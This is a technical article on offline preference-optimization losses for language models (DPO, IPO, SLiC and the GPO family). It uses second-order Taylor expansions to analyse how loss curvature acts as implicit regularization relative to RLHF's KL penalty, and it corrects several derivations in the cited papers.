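# Taylor expansion of offline preference losses and the regularization implied by loss curvature

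## Preference pairs, margins and the KL penalty

Offline preference optimization methods train a language model on human judgements collected beforehand. Each record in the dataset holds a prompt, two responses to it, and a rater's choice between them. Training raises the probability of the chosen responses relative to the rejected ones. As in ordinary supervised learning, the model generates no text while it trains, so the process takes less compute than reinforcement learning. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is the best-known of these methods, and IPO and SLiC are two others.

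The model that enters this training is usually already decent, and developers want to improve it without losing what it can do. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method, therefore includes an explicit penalty on distance from the starting model. The offline losses have no such term, but *Generalized Preference Optimization* (GPO; Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) showed that they have something that may stand in for it. Near the starting model, a quadratic approximates the loss, and its squared term penalizes movement away from that model.

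### The reward and the penalty

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response, so in reinforcement learning terms it is a policy. The policy being trained, π_θ, has parameters θ and assigns probability π_θ(y) to response y. The notation omits the prompt because the formulas apply to one prompt at a time. The reference policy π_ref is a frozen copy of the model as it was at the start of training. In each pair, y_w is the response the rater preferred and y_l is the one the rater rejected.

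For each pair in the dataset, a rater compared two responses drawn independently from the sampling distribution μ. In the basic recipe of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, μ is π_ref, though they add that people would in practice like to reuse public datasets. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, reused a public dataset of 64,000 human preferences over summaries that several other models had written. Responses are on-policy if they come from the policy in training, π_θ, and off-policy otherwise. Even a dataset sampled from π_ref becomes off-policy once training changes π_θ.

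RLHF uses such pairs in two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that maps a response to a single number r(y). They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers one response depends only on the difference in reward:

p(y_w ≻ y_l) = σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Equal rewards give even odds. A difference of log 3, about 1.10, gives the better response three wins in four (all logarithms are natural). In the second stage, developers train the policy to maximize

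E[r(y)] − β·KL(π_θ, π_ref).

The expectation is over responses sampled from the policy π_θ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π_θ, π_ref), is the average of log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)) over those responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise, and the coefficient β > 0 sets how heavily the objective penalizes it.

The penalty matters because a reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and a policy that produces other kinds of text can get high scores for bad answers. Rafailov and colleagues also say the penalty preserves variety, since without it the policy may collapse onto a single high-scoring response. The standard implementation subtracts β·log π_θ(y)/π_ref(y) from the reward of each sampled response and passes the result to PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The KL penalty therefore always applies to text that the current policy produces.

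### From reward differences to margins

The RLHF objective has an exact solution. For any reward function r, the best policy is

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, collect the reward and the penalty under one logarithm. The objective then becomes

β·log Z − β·KL(π_θ, π*).

The first part does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero exactly when π_θ = π*. A high reward therefore multiplies a response's reference probability by a large factor, and a large β shrinks that factor towards one.

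As a recipe this is useless for a language model, because Z runs over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues got round the obstacle by solving the formula for the reward:

r(y) = β·log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β·log Z.

Subtracting the reward of y_l from the reward of y_w cancels Z, leaving only probabilities that we can compute directly from the two models.

Three definitions make the result compact. The log ratio a(y) = log π_θ(y)/π_ref(y) is the change in a response's log probability since the start of training. The margin ρ = a(y_w) − a(y_l) measures how far the policy has shifted towards the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The scaled margin is z = βρ. (*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) uses "margin" more broadly, for any difference between the scores of the two responses; ρ is the case where the score is the log ratio.) For the optimal policy,

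r(y_w) − r(y_l) = βρ.

The relation also runs backwards. Any policy π_θ is the optimum for some reward function, namely β·a(y), which Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward. A loss that trains a reward model through reward differences therefore converts directly into a loss on the policy: replace the difference with βρ and minimize

E_μ[f(βρ)],

where f is a scalar function and E_μ averages over the pairs in the dataset. If f(z) = −log σ(z), the loss that fits a Bradley–Terry reward model, the result is DPO. The substitution does depend on which divergence the RLHF objective contains; Wang, Jiang and colleagues, in *Beyond Reverse KL*, derive different maps from reward to policy for other divergences.

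An example with invented numbers:

| | y_w | y_l |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling distribution μ(y) | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Reference policy π_ref(y) | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Trained policy π_θ(y) | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Log ratio a(y) | log 1.5 = 0.405 | log 0.5 = −0.693 |

The margin is ρ = 0.405 + 0.693 = 1.099, which is log 3. With β = 0.1 the scaled margin is 0.110, and with β = 1 it is 1.099. The probabilities under μ affect only how often the pair is sampled, not the margin. Two independent draws from μ produce the pair with probability 2 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.01, while two draws from π_θ would produce it with probability 0.0012. The pair therefore counts about eight times as heavily in the offline loss as it would in an average over the trained policy's own responses.

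The example also shows the effect of β in a loss with no explicit penalty term. Under Bradley–Terry, a scaled margin of 1.099 corresponds to raters who choose y_w three times in four, and one of 0.110 to raters who choose it 53% of the time. Representing the three-in-four preference with β = 0.1 requires a margin of 10·log 3, or about 11, which multiplies the odds of y_w against y_l by 59,049, whereas with β = 1 the odds only have to triple.

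The margin doesn't change when the log-probabilities of both responses shift by the same amount. If training had instead left π_θ(y_w) at 0.015 and π_θ(y_l) at 0.01, both responses would have lost probability, but the margin would still be log 3.

### Six losses

DPO's derivation relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption, but Tang and colleagues drop it and treat the problem as binary classification. The classifier's score is the reward difference, and a classification is correct when the score is positive for the response the rater preferred. Statisticians use many functions f as smoother substitutes for the error count. The GPO paper takes six of them, three of which correspond to existing methods. The last three columns show each loss evaluated at the start of training and on the pair above.

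| Loss | f(z) | Method | z = 0 | z = 0.110 (β = 0.1) | z = 1.099 (β = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−z)) | DPO | 0.693 | 0.640 | 0.288 |
| Squared | (z − 1)² | IPO | 1 | 0.792 | 0.010 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − z) | SLiC | 1 | 0.890 | 0 |
| Exponential | e^(−z) | none before GPO | 1 | 0.896 | 0.333 |
| Truncated quadratic | (max(0, 1 − z))² | none before GPO | 1 | 0.792 | 0 |
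| Savage | 1/(1 + e^z)² | none before GPO | 0.250 | 0.223 | 0.063 |

The exponential loss comes from AdaBoost, an algorithm that combines many weak classifiers. The truncated quadratic is a smoothed hinge, and the Savage loss was proposed for data with outliers. All six losses slope downwards at z = 0. Tang and colleagues impose this condition, f′(0) < 0, so that the first training steps move the policy towards preferred responses. The Savage loss is not convex, although they describe all six as convex. A convex curve never bends downwards, but the Savage loss has a negative second derivative for z below −log 2, about −0.69. It does curve upwards at z = 0, so the error doesn't affect an approximation around zero margin.

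SLiC is the oldest of the three named methods. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), the original loss dates from 2022; Zhao and colleagues adapted it to human preferences in May 2023, the same month DPO appeared. IPO followed in October 2023, in the preprint of *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, published 2024). Six of its seven authors later co-wrote the GPO paper.

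The GPO versions sometimes differ from the methods as first published. Zhao and colleagues applied the hinge to raw log probabilities, with no reference policy inside it, and added a cross-entropy term that trains the model on target responses to keep it near its starting point. Tang and colleagues use log ratios in the hinge and omit the cross-entropy term, so their "SLiC" results are for a hinge loss on the margin. The GPO version of IPO differs from the original only in notation. Azar and colleagues regress ρ towards 1/(2τ), where τ is their regularization coefficient, and this matches the squared loss in the table, up to a constant factor, if β = 2τ.

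### What the equivalence covers

Rafailov and colleagues motivated DPO by its equivalence to RLHF, and Tang and colleagues extend the argument to the whole family of offline losses E_μ[f(βρ)]. By their Theorem 1, the global minimizer π* of such a loss is also the policy that maximizes E[r] − β·KL(π_θ, π_ref), where r is the reward function that globally minimizes E_μ[f(r(y_w) − r(y_l))].

Every reward function equals β·a(y) plus a constant for exactly one policy, its optimal policy. The constant cancels in the reward difference, so the offline loss of that policy equals the reward-model loss of that reward function. A policy therefore minimizes the offline loss exactly when it is optimal for a reward function that minimizes the reward-model loss.

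The reward in the theorem depends on f. For the logistic loss, if raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, the minimizing reward equals the true reward up to a constant. For the squared loss, it is the probability that a response beats a random draw from μ, up to scale and a constant. Two offline losses can therefore each be equivalent to RLHF and still have different optimal policies.

A global minimizer also has to exist. Azar and colleagues explicitly assume this in their earlier version of the result, which covers the logistic loss, because a response that wins every comparison would otherwise need an infinite reward. The derivation also assumes that the policy can be any probability distribution, and with real data the coverage of μ matters too. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a condition on how the reference policy ranks each pair.

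Theorem 1 concerns only global minimizers, though, which is its main limitation for the question of regularization. Gradient descent starts at π_ref, where every margin is zero, and follows the local slope of the loss until the developer stops it, which may be far from any global minimum. The theorem does not imply that the KL divergence stays small along the way, or that a step which lowers the offline loss improves the RLHF objective. Tang and colleagues themselves criticize earlier arguments for offline losses for relying heavily on global minimization, which training may not achieve in practice.

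### Slope, curvature and the missing term

To study the path near its start, one needs a description of f near z = 0, and a Taylor expansion supplies it. The second-order expansion replaces a smooth function with the parabola that has the same value, slope and curvature at a chosen point:

f(z) ≈ f(0) + f′(0)·z + ½·f″(0)·z².

The first derivative f′(0) is the slope at zero. The second derivative f″(0) is the curvature there, the rate at which the slope changes as z grows, which is zero for a straight line. For the exponential loss, the second-order expansion is 1 − z + z²/2. At z = 0.110 it gives 0.8962, and the true value is 0.8960. At z = 1.099 it gives 0.505, and the true value is 0.333, so the approximation is accurate close to zero but poor further out.

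RLHF restrains the policy with an explicit KL term, which the training program estimates from fresh samples and subtracts from the reward. An offline loss contains π_ref only inside ρ. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint in DPO as implicit in the use of the reference model, which is a fair description of the formula but doesn't explain the mechanism. Dividing by π_ref sets the point where the margin is zero, but doesn't by itself penalize moving away from that point. On a single pair, the logistic loss keeps falling as the margin grows from 1 to 10 to 100. This leaves open what holds the policy near the reference when the loss has no explicit KL term.

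## The second-order expansion and the penalty it contains

Putting z = βρ into the second-order expansion and averaging over the dataset gives

E_μ[f(βρ)] ≈ f(0) + f′(0)β·E_μ[ρ] + ½f″(0)β²·E_μ[ρ²].

The constant f(0) has no effect on training. Tang and colleagues call the linear term "preference optimization" and the quadratic term "offline regularization". Because f′(0) is negative, a policy lowers the linear term by raising its average margin, that is, by shifting probability towards preferred responses. If f″(0) > 0, the quadratic term penalizes large shifts. It is smallest when every margin is zero, as at the start of training, and grows with the square of the margin in either direction. It equals f″(0)β² times the μ-weighted squared loss, ½E_μ[ρ²].

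Only the linear term depends on which responses the raters preferred. Suppose a rater prefers y to y′ with probability p, and let d = a(y) − a(y′). The margin ρ is d if the rater prefers y and −d otherwise, so its average is (2p − 1)d, while ρ² is d² in both cases. Swapping every label would therefore flip the sign of the linear term but not change the quadratic term. If raters split evenly on a pair, its linear term averages to zero, leaving only the quadratic term, which pulls the margin towards zero.

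Tang and colleagues give small ρ as the condition for the approximation. Strictly, z must be small for nearly all pairs, not just on average. With β = 0.1, a margin of 5 gives z = 0.5, where the expansion of the logistic loss is off by 0.0003.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, applied the same approximation to DPO's gradient, in which each pair has weight σ(−z) ≈ ½ − z/4. They analysed a variant of DPO where the chosen responses come from a fixed distribution and the policy generates the rejected ones as it trains. For small β, the ½ term gives supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, and the z/4 term adds a penalty on KL(π_θ, π_ref) with weight β/2 relative to the fine-tuning loss.

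To test this, they compared the variant with fine-tuning alone, which has no penalty. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general conversation, the model scored 37.6 with online DPO and 35.8 with fine-tuning. On the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the scores were 79.7 and 79.5. These results are consistent with the quadratic term being small in practice, though benchmark scores don't measure how far either model moved from its reference.

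### Every smooth loss is locally IPO

The curvature ratio κ = f″(0)/|f′(0)| measures the strength of the quadratic term relative to the linear one. For a single pair, completing the square gives

f(0) + f′(0)z + ½f″(0)z² = A(κz − 1)² + f(0) − A, where A = f′(0)²/(2f″(0)).

Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms it, since Aκ² = ½f″(0) and 2Aκ = |f′(0)| = −f′(0). Averaging over the dataset then gives

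E_μ[f(βρ)] ≈ A·E_μ[(κβρ − 1)²] + constant.

This is the IPO loss with coefficient β′ = κβ, multiplied by a positive number A that doesn't change which policy is best. So every smooth loss with f′(0) < 0 and f″(0) > 0 behaves like IPO near the reference. Tang and colleagues state this result and treat κβ as the relative strength of regularization.

The square has to stay inside the expectation. Tang and colleagues write (κβ·E_μ[ρ] − 1)² in the middle line of their appendix derivation, which depends only on the average margin and so omits the variance of κβρ across pairs. Suppose κβρ is 3 on half the pairs and −1 on the other half. The average is 1, so the misplaced square gives zero, the lowest possible value, even though the policy overshoots on half the pairs and has the wrong sign on the other half. The correct expression gives 4. Their final line has the square in the right place, so the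 error doesn't affect the result.

The slope of the approximate loss with respect to a pair's margin is

−|f′(0)|β(1 − κβρ).

At zero margin, gradient descent pushes the margin up at full strength. The push weakens linearly as the margin grows, stops at ρ = 1/(κβ), and reverses beyond that point.

The parabola is accurate near z = 0, but the quadratic term hardly matters there. For DPO with β = 0.1 and a margin of 1, it is 2.5% of the size of the linear term. On a pair where raters are unanimous, the gradients of the two terms cancel at z = 1/κ, which is 1 or 2 for the smooth losses in GPO, whatever the value of β. At that distance from zero, the parabola may approximate the actual loss poorly.

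### Slope and curvature of the six losses

| Loss | f′(0) | f″(0) | κ | z where the parabola is lowest (1/κ) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic (DPO) | −½ | ¼ | ½ | 2 |
| Squared (IPO) | −2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | −1 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Exponential | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Truncated quadratic | −2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Savage | −¼ | ⅛ | ½ | 2 |

Multiplying a loss by a constant changes its slope and curvature by the same factor, so κ does not change. Tang and colleagues divide the logistic loss by log 2 in one of their plots, and its κ is still ½. The squared and truncated quadratic losses are the same function up to z = 1, so all their local quantities agree. κ does not depend on the tail, so the exponential loss can have the same κ as both even though it keeps falling at large z, where the squared loss rises.

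Around zero, SLiC's hinge loss is the straight line 1 − z, so its expansion there has no quadratic term and is exact up to the kink at z = 1. Tang and colleagues say the expansion "does not work natively" for SLiC because the hinge isn't smooth, but the kink doesn't prevent an expansion around zero. Below z = 1, nothing in the hinge loss pulls the policy back towards the reference, so any restraint the loss provides comes from the kink. A κ of zero therefore doesn't mean that SLiC is unregularized, because a local expansion around zero doesn't include the kink's effect.

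With s = 1/(1 + e^z), the second derivative of the Savage loss, the one non-convex member of the family, is

f″(z) = 2s²(1 − s)(2 − 3s).

The second derivative changes sign at s = ⅔, or z = −log 2. The slope is steepest there, at −0.30, and by z = −3 it is only −0.09, compared with −0.95 for the logistic loss. A pair that the model ranks firmly against the rater's choice therefore has little influence on training, which is useful if the label is wrong. Tang and colleagues assume convexity in their derivation, but completing the square depends only on the signs of f′(0) and f″(0), so the Savage loss still matches IPO to second order near z = 0.

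### κ has no meaning without β

If we replace f(z) with g(z) = f(cz) for some positive c, the slope at zero becomes c·f′(0) and the curvature becomes c²·f″(0), so κ becomes cκ. But g with coefficient β/c is the same training loss as f with coefficient β. The value of κ therefore depends on how we write the loss, and only the product κβ describes the algorithm.

Papers on IPO imply different values of κ. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* writes the loss as (βρ − ½)², which has slope −1 and curvature 2 at zero, so κ = 2, whereas κ = 1 in GPO. The two losses are the same up to a constant factor, because the survey's β equals the original coefficient τ and GPO's equals 2τ, so κβ = 2τ in both. Comparing κ alone would give IPO four times DPO's relative curvature in the survey's notation and twice in GPO's.

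Near the reference, choosing a loss with more curvature has the same effect as increasing β. Two smooth losses with the same κβ are identical to second order except for the factor A, which only rescales the gradient. Any other difference between them comes from the higher-order terms.

### Converting a DPO coefficient

Pan and colleagues report that people often run DPO with β between 0.03 and 0.1. The locally equivalent IPO coefficient is half the DPO value in GPO's notation, and a quarter of it in terms of the original τ:

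| DPO β | IPO β′ (GPO notation) | IPO τ (original notation) | Margin at which IPO stops pushing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.03 | 0.015 | 0.0075 | 66.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 20 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 |

As a check, when β = 0.1 and a pair has margin 1, the DPO loss is log(1 + e^(−0.1)) = 0.644397. For the logistic loss, A = ½, so the IPO form gives ½(0.05 × 1 − 1)² + 0.693147 − ½ = 0.644397, which matches the DPO loss to six decimal places.

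A margin of 20 multiplies the odds of y_w against y_l by about 485 million, but small changes to each token's probability can produce it. A response's log probability is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments that a model generates one at a time. If both responses are 200 tokens long and the shift is spread evenly over all their tokens, each token's log probability has to change by 0.05, or about 5% of its probability.

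Running DPO and IPO at the same nominal setting is an easy mistake, because their penalties then differ. IPO with β′ = 0.1 has twice the relative quadratic penalty of DPO with β = 0.1, and IPO with τ = 0.1 has four times as much. The conversion in the table matches the penalties only at the start of training. When IPO is converted to match DPO with β = 0.1, its loss reaches its minimum at a margin of 20, where the slope of the DPO loss is still 24% of its starting value.

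### Is the quadratic term a regularizer?

Tang and colleagues' name for the quadratic term suggests a penalty on movement that is separate from learning preferences. The same algebra also supports describing the term as helping to fit the preferences.

Go back to the two responses y and y′, of which raters prefer y with probability p. Averaged over raters, the approximate loss is

f(0) − |f′(0)|β(2p − 1)d + ½f″(0)β²d²,

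and its minimum is at

d* = (2p − 1)/(κβ).

Under this calibration interpretation, the quadratic term determines the margin that corresponds to a given level of agreement among raters. Without it, the best margin would be infinite for any p above ½, and the policy would treat a 51% preference like a unanimous one.

The logistic loss shows how closely the description fits. Its exact minimum for the pair is at βd = log(p/(1 − p)), the log odds that the Bradley–Terry model prescribes. Near p = ½ the log odds are approximately 2(2p − 1), and this is (2p − 1)/κ for κ = ½. So the curvature of the DPO loss at zero is just what it takes to get Bradley–Terry right for nearly even preferences. For β = 0.1, and a policy that can set each margin freely:

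| Raters who prefer y | Best d under DPO | Best d under the equivalent IPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 4.05 | 4 |
| 75% | 10.99 | 10 |
| 90% | 21.97 | 16 |
| 100% | infinite | 20 |

The origin of f also favours reading the quadratic term as calibration. In RLHF, f first appears in the loss that trains the reward model, where the same expansion gives a term quadratic in the reward difference. That term doesn't penalize distance from π_ref, because the reward model's loss doesn't contain π_ref. It becomes a penalty on the policy's movement only after βρ is substituted for the reward difference.

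A fixed penalty also doesn't explain what DPO does when preferences are unanimous. The log odds are then infinite, and so is the best margin. Azar and colleagues point out that this can easily happen by accident. If raters prefer y 80% of the time but the dataset contains only a few comparisons, y may win all of them. The best policy for that dataset then gives y′ zero probability, however large the regularization coefficient is. On the calibration reading, this is expected because DPO is fitting an estimated preference of 100%.

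*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) explains the regularization in IPO in similar terms. IPO uses the same target for every pair, βρ = ½ in that paper's notation. For pairs with a clear winner, this target is lower than the margin a reward model would assign, so IPO damps their signal, and the paper identifies this damping as the source of the regularization. For close pairs, the target is too high, so IPO amplifies their signal, which a pure penalty on movement would never do.

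However, which pairs count as clear depends on the scale of β, for the reason given above. Also, every record has the same target, but the fitted margins can differ. Azar and colleagues prove that, on average over the data, regressing on individual labels has the same minimizer as regressing on 1/τ times the difference between the two responses' win rates against μ. If raters disagree about a pair, their conflicting labels pull the fitted margin below the target.

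The penalty reading better explains cases where no assignment of margins can fit the preferences. Suppose there are only three possible responses, and raters always prefer y₁ to y₂, y₂ to y₃, and y₃ to y₁. Calibration would require a margin of 1/(κβ) on each pair, which is impossible because the margins around the cycle must sum to zero. If the three pairs are equally frequent, the linear term cancels and only the quadratic penalty remains, so the best policy is π_ref itself.

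A second case is a reference policy that has the ranking badly wrong. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) rewrites IPO's target in terms of the trained model's own log odds, log π_θ(y_w)/π_θ(y_l). The target is then the reference model's log odds plus 1/(2τ). If the reference favours the rejected response by 30 in log odds and 1/(2τ) is 20, a policy with zero IPO loss still favours the rejected response by 10. The policy stays close to π_ref at the expense of the rater's choice, as one would expect from a penalty on movement.

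The formula for d* reconciles the two readings. The reward in Tang and colleagues' equivalence theorem doesn't depend on β. For a single pair with p near ½, the fitted reward difference is (2p − 1)/κ, and dividing it by β gives the margin. So κ determines the size of the fitted rewards, while β determines how much reward is needed to justify moving away from π_ref. Doubling κ halves the rewards, so with the KL coefficient unchanged the policy moves half as far. Doubling β also makes the policy move half as far, but leaves the rewards unchanged. "Regularizer" therefore fairly describes the combined effect of κβ, but describing κ alone as the strength of a built-in KL penalty is misleading.

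The quadratic term penalizes only differences within pairs. Zero margins therefore guarantee only that the ratio π_θ(y)/π_ref(y) is the same for every response y that μ can produce. Tang and colleagues make the stronger claim that, at the term's minimum, π_θ(y) equals π_ref(y) for all of those responses. But if the dataset contains two responses with reference probabilities 0.02 and 0.04, a policy that gives them 0.01 and 0.02 and moves the remaining 0.03 to responses outside the dataset incurs no penalty.

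*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) raises this objection against both DPO and IPO, which control the ratio between two responses' probabilities but not the probabilities themselves. In their proof that IPO has a unique optimum, Azar and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that μ and π_ref have the same support and that the policy gives no probability outside it. The common ratio must then be one, because the probabilities under the policy and under π_ref each sum to one. How the penalty compares with KL depends on where the responses come from.

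### Margin losses as regularizers of probability estimates

Tang and colleagues relate κ to the regularization built into convex losses, citing *A View of Margin Losses as Regularizers of Probability Estimates* (Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos, 2015), which studies binary classifiers. The connection is real, but the regularization in that paper applies to a different quantity, and its measure of strength runs in the opposite direction to κ.

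A classifier of this kind assigns a score v to each input, and a loss φ(v) penalizes low scores on correctly labelled examples. For many losses, the best score corresponds one-to-one with the probability that the label is positive, so scores can be converted into probabilities. For the logistic loss, the conversion is e^v/(1 + e^v). Training on a finite sample leaves some error in the score, which causes an error in the probability of approximately the score error times the slope of the conversion curve. Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos define the regularization strength of a loss as the reciprocal of that slope. They call φ a regularization loss if its strength is at least one at every score.

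The conversion curve of the logistic loss has a maximum slope of ¼, so the loss has a strength of at least 4. For the exponential loss, the maximum slope is ½ and the strength is at least 2. A score error of 0.2 therefore shifts the estimated probability by at most 0.05 with the logistic loss and 0.10 with the exponential loss.

To relate strength to the shape of the loss, Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos use the same second-order expansion as GPO. They define the loss margin as the score at which the parabola is lowest,

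−φ′(0)/φ″(0),

and this is 1/κ. Under mild conditions on the conversion curve, they prove that the regularization strength at zero is twice the loss margin, or 2/κ. The logistic loss, with κ = ½, is more strongly regularized than the exponential loss, with κ = 1. By Tang and colleagues' measure it is the other way round at equal β.

Both rankings follow from the fact that, with the logistic loss, a given change in probability near one half corresponds to twice as large a change in score. This helps a classifier because errors in the score affect the probability estimate less. In offline preference learning, however, the score is βρ, the policy's scaled movement away from its reference, so the policy has to move twice as far to represent the same preference.

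Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos derive a generalization benefit from higher strength. For boosted classifiers, an upper bound on the probability of error tightens as the ratio of the strength at zero to the size of the classifier's weights increases. The loss thus amplifies the ordinary regularization that keeps weights small. Their argument doesn't involve a reference model. Tang and colleagues suggest that the theory may inform the design of offline losses, but choosing losses with a high strength on this basis would, at a fixed β, weaken the pull towards π_ref.

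Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos also recognize the problem of scale. Stretching a loss horizontally, from φ(v) to φ(v/σ), multiplies its loss margin by σ, but they consider the stretched loss fundamentally the same, since rescaling the classifier's inputs would have the same effect. They therefore describe a loss by two functions: the link function, which maps probabilities to best scores and determines the regularization strength, and a "binding function", which determines how the loss treats examples far from the decision boundary.

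The logistic and Savage losses show why both are necessary. For a preference probability p, both expected losses are minimized at a score of log(p/(1 − p)), so they have the same κ. But on pairs that the model ranks the wrong way, the slope of the logistic loss approaches −1, while that of the Savage loss approaches zero.

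## When the squared penalty matches the KL penalty

RLHF's KL penalty averages over responses from the policy being trained, while the squared penalty in an offline loss averages over pairs from a dataset. When the pairs also come from the policy being trained, the two penalties have different values, but their gradients point in the same direction.

### The gradient on the policy's own responses

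Let s(y) = ∇log π_θ(y), the gradient of a response's log probability with respect to the parameters. Its average over the policy's own responses is zero, because

Σ π_θ(y)·∇log π_θ(y) = Σ ∇π_θ(y) = ∇1 = 0.

The KL divergence is the sum of π_θ(y)·a(y) over all responses, so θ enters it twice. Changing θ changes how often the policy produces each response, which contributes E[a(y)s(y)] to the gradient. It also changes the log ratios themselves, which contributes E[s(y)] = 0. Hence

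∇KL(π_θ, π_ref) = E[a(y)s(y)].

For the squared penalty, draw two independent responses y₁ and y₂ from π_θ and then treat them as fixed data. Since the rater's choice doesn't affect ρ², take ρ = a(y₁) − a(y₂). The reference policy is frozen, so ∇ρ = s(y₁) − s(y₂) and

∇½ρ² = ρ∇ρ = [a(y₁) − a(y₂)]·[s(y₁) − s(y₂)].

Multiplying out gives four products. The products a(y₁)s(y₁) and a(y₂)s(y₂) each average to ∇KL. In the cross terms the two factors are independent, so each average is E[a]·E[s], which is zero. Therefore

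E[∇½ρ²] = 2∇KL(π_θ, π_ref).

The factor 2 is there because a pair contains two responses and each contributes one KL gradient.

Tang and colleagues omit the factor 2 from this identity, their Equation 8, in both the preprint and the conference version. In the appendix, they differentiate ½ρ² but mistakenly leave the ½ in front of the result. Their equation would be correct if ρ were the log ratio of a single response, but they define it as the difference between the log ratios of two responses, and their proof uses pairs.

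A case with only two possible responses confirms the factor. Let the reference give each response probability ½, and let the policy give the first one probability p = σ(θ), so that θ is the log odds. The derivative of the KL divergence with respect to p is log(p/(1 − p)) = θ, and the derivative of p with respect to θ is p(1 − p), so

∇KL = p(1 − p)θ.

Two independent draws differ with probability 2p(1 − p). When they differ, the penalty ½ρ² equals ½θ², whose derivative is θ. When they agree, the margin is zero. The expected gradient of the penalty is therefore 2p(1 − p)θ. At p = 0.75, where θ = log 3, the KL gradient is 0.206 and the squared penalty's expected gradient is 0.412.

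The missing factor doesn't change the direction of the gradient, so Tang and colleagues' qualitative point still holds. With on-policy samples, the squared penalty pulls the policy in the same direction as the KL penalty. The factor does matter when converting the curvature of a loss into a KL coefficient.

### VarGrad and the order of operations

Tang and colleagues note that Richter, Boustati and colleagues derived a very similar result earlier, in *VarGrad* (2020). That paper is about variational inference, which adjusts a tractable probability distribution to approximate one that is hard to compute. It defines a "log-variance loss" as half the variance of the log ratio between the two distributions. The variance can be taken under any sampling distribution, which Richter and colleagues call the reference distribution. Their reference distribution corresponds to μ here, not π_ref, which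 corresponds to the distribution they want to approximate.

In the notation of preference learning, the log-variance loss is ½Var_μ(a). For two independent draws, half the expected squared difference equals the variance, so

½E_μ[ρ²] = Var_μ(a).

The μ-weighted squared loss is therefore twice the log-variance loss. Richter and colleagues prove that the gradient of the log-variance loss, evaluated with samples from the distribution being trained, equals the KL gradient, so the gradient of the squared loss is 2∇KL, as above. Tang and colleagues also equate ½E[ρ²] with the full variance when they discuss VarGrad, which implies the factor of 2 missing from their equation.

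The expression with the stray ½, ½[a(y₁) − a(y₂)]·[s(y₁) − s(y₂)], correctly estimates ∇KL. It is the VarGrad estimator for a batch of two samples. But it is the gradient of ¼ρ², while the penalty in the expansion is built from ½ρ².

Using a difference of log ratios has two practical benefits. Any constant shared by all responses cancels, so Richter and colleagues can drop a normalizing constant they can't compute, much as log Z cancels in the derivation of DPO. The difference can also reduce noise. The plain estimate a(y)s(y) fluctuates widely if all the log ratios share a large offset, even though the offset contributes nothing on average. Richter and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their estimator has lower variance than the plain one given enough samples. A preference pair supplies only two samples, so the theorem doesn't guarantee lower variance in that case.

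They also warn that the identity holds only if one differentiates first and sets the sampling distribution equal to the trained distribution afterwards. The two-response example shows what goes wrong in the other order. Under the policy's own samples, the variance of the log ratio is

p(1 − p)θ².

If the sampling probabilities are held fixed, the derivative is 2p(1 − p)θ, as before. If they vary with θ, the derivative has a second term, p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)θ², which is negative when p is above ½. At p = 0.75, this term reduces the derivative from 0.412 to 0.299.

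The variance peaks at about p = 0.92 and then falls to zero as p approaches 1, because a policy that almost always gives the same response has almost no variation in its log ratio. Past the peak, gradient descent on the full variance would push the policy towards certainty, even though the KL divergence keeps rising towards log 2.

In code, Richter and colleagues get the right order by sampling, applying a stop-gradient to the samples, and then differentiating the empirical variance. Training on a preference dataset follows this order automatically because the responses are already fixed.

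### Pairs drawn from the reference policy

A dataset drawn from μ = π_ref is on-policy only at the first training step, when every margin and both gradients are zero. The identity holds trivially at that step. To learn anything about offline training, we have to compare how fast the two penalties grow as the policy moves away from π_ref while the data stay fixed.

Tang and colleagues say that the penalties are highly correlated near the reference, but they do not derive the constant that relates them or the resulting objective. We derive both below, using only their expansion and some algebra.

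Write E₀ for an average over π_ref. Since π_θ(y) = π_ref(y)·e^(a(y)) and probabilities sum to one, E₀[e^a] = 1. Expanding the exponential for small log ratios gives

E₀[a] ≈ −½E₀[a²].

The average log ratio under π_ref is thus slightly negative, and of second order in a. The KL divergence is

KL(π_θ, π_ref) = E₀[e^a·a] ≈ E₀[a] + E₀[a²] ≈ ½E₀[a²].

The squared penalty is the variance of a under π_ref, which is E₀[a²] minus a fourth-order term. So

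½E[ρ²] ≈ 2KL(π_θ, π_ref),

with the same factor 2 as in the gradient identity. In the two-response example with θ = 0.2, the squared penalty is 0.0100 and twice the KL divergence is 0.00995.

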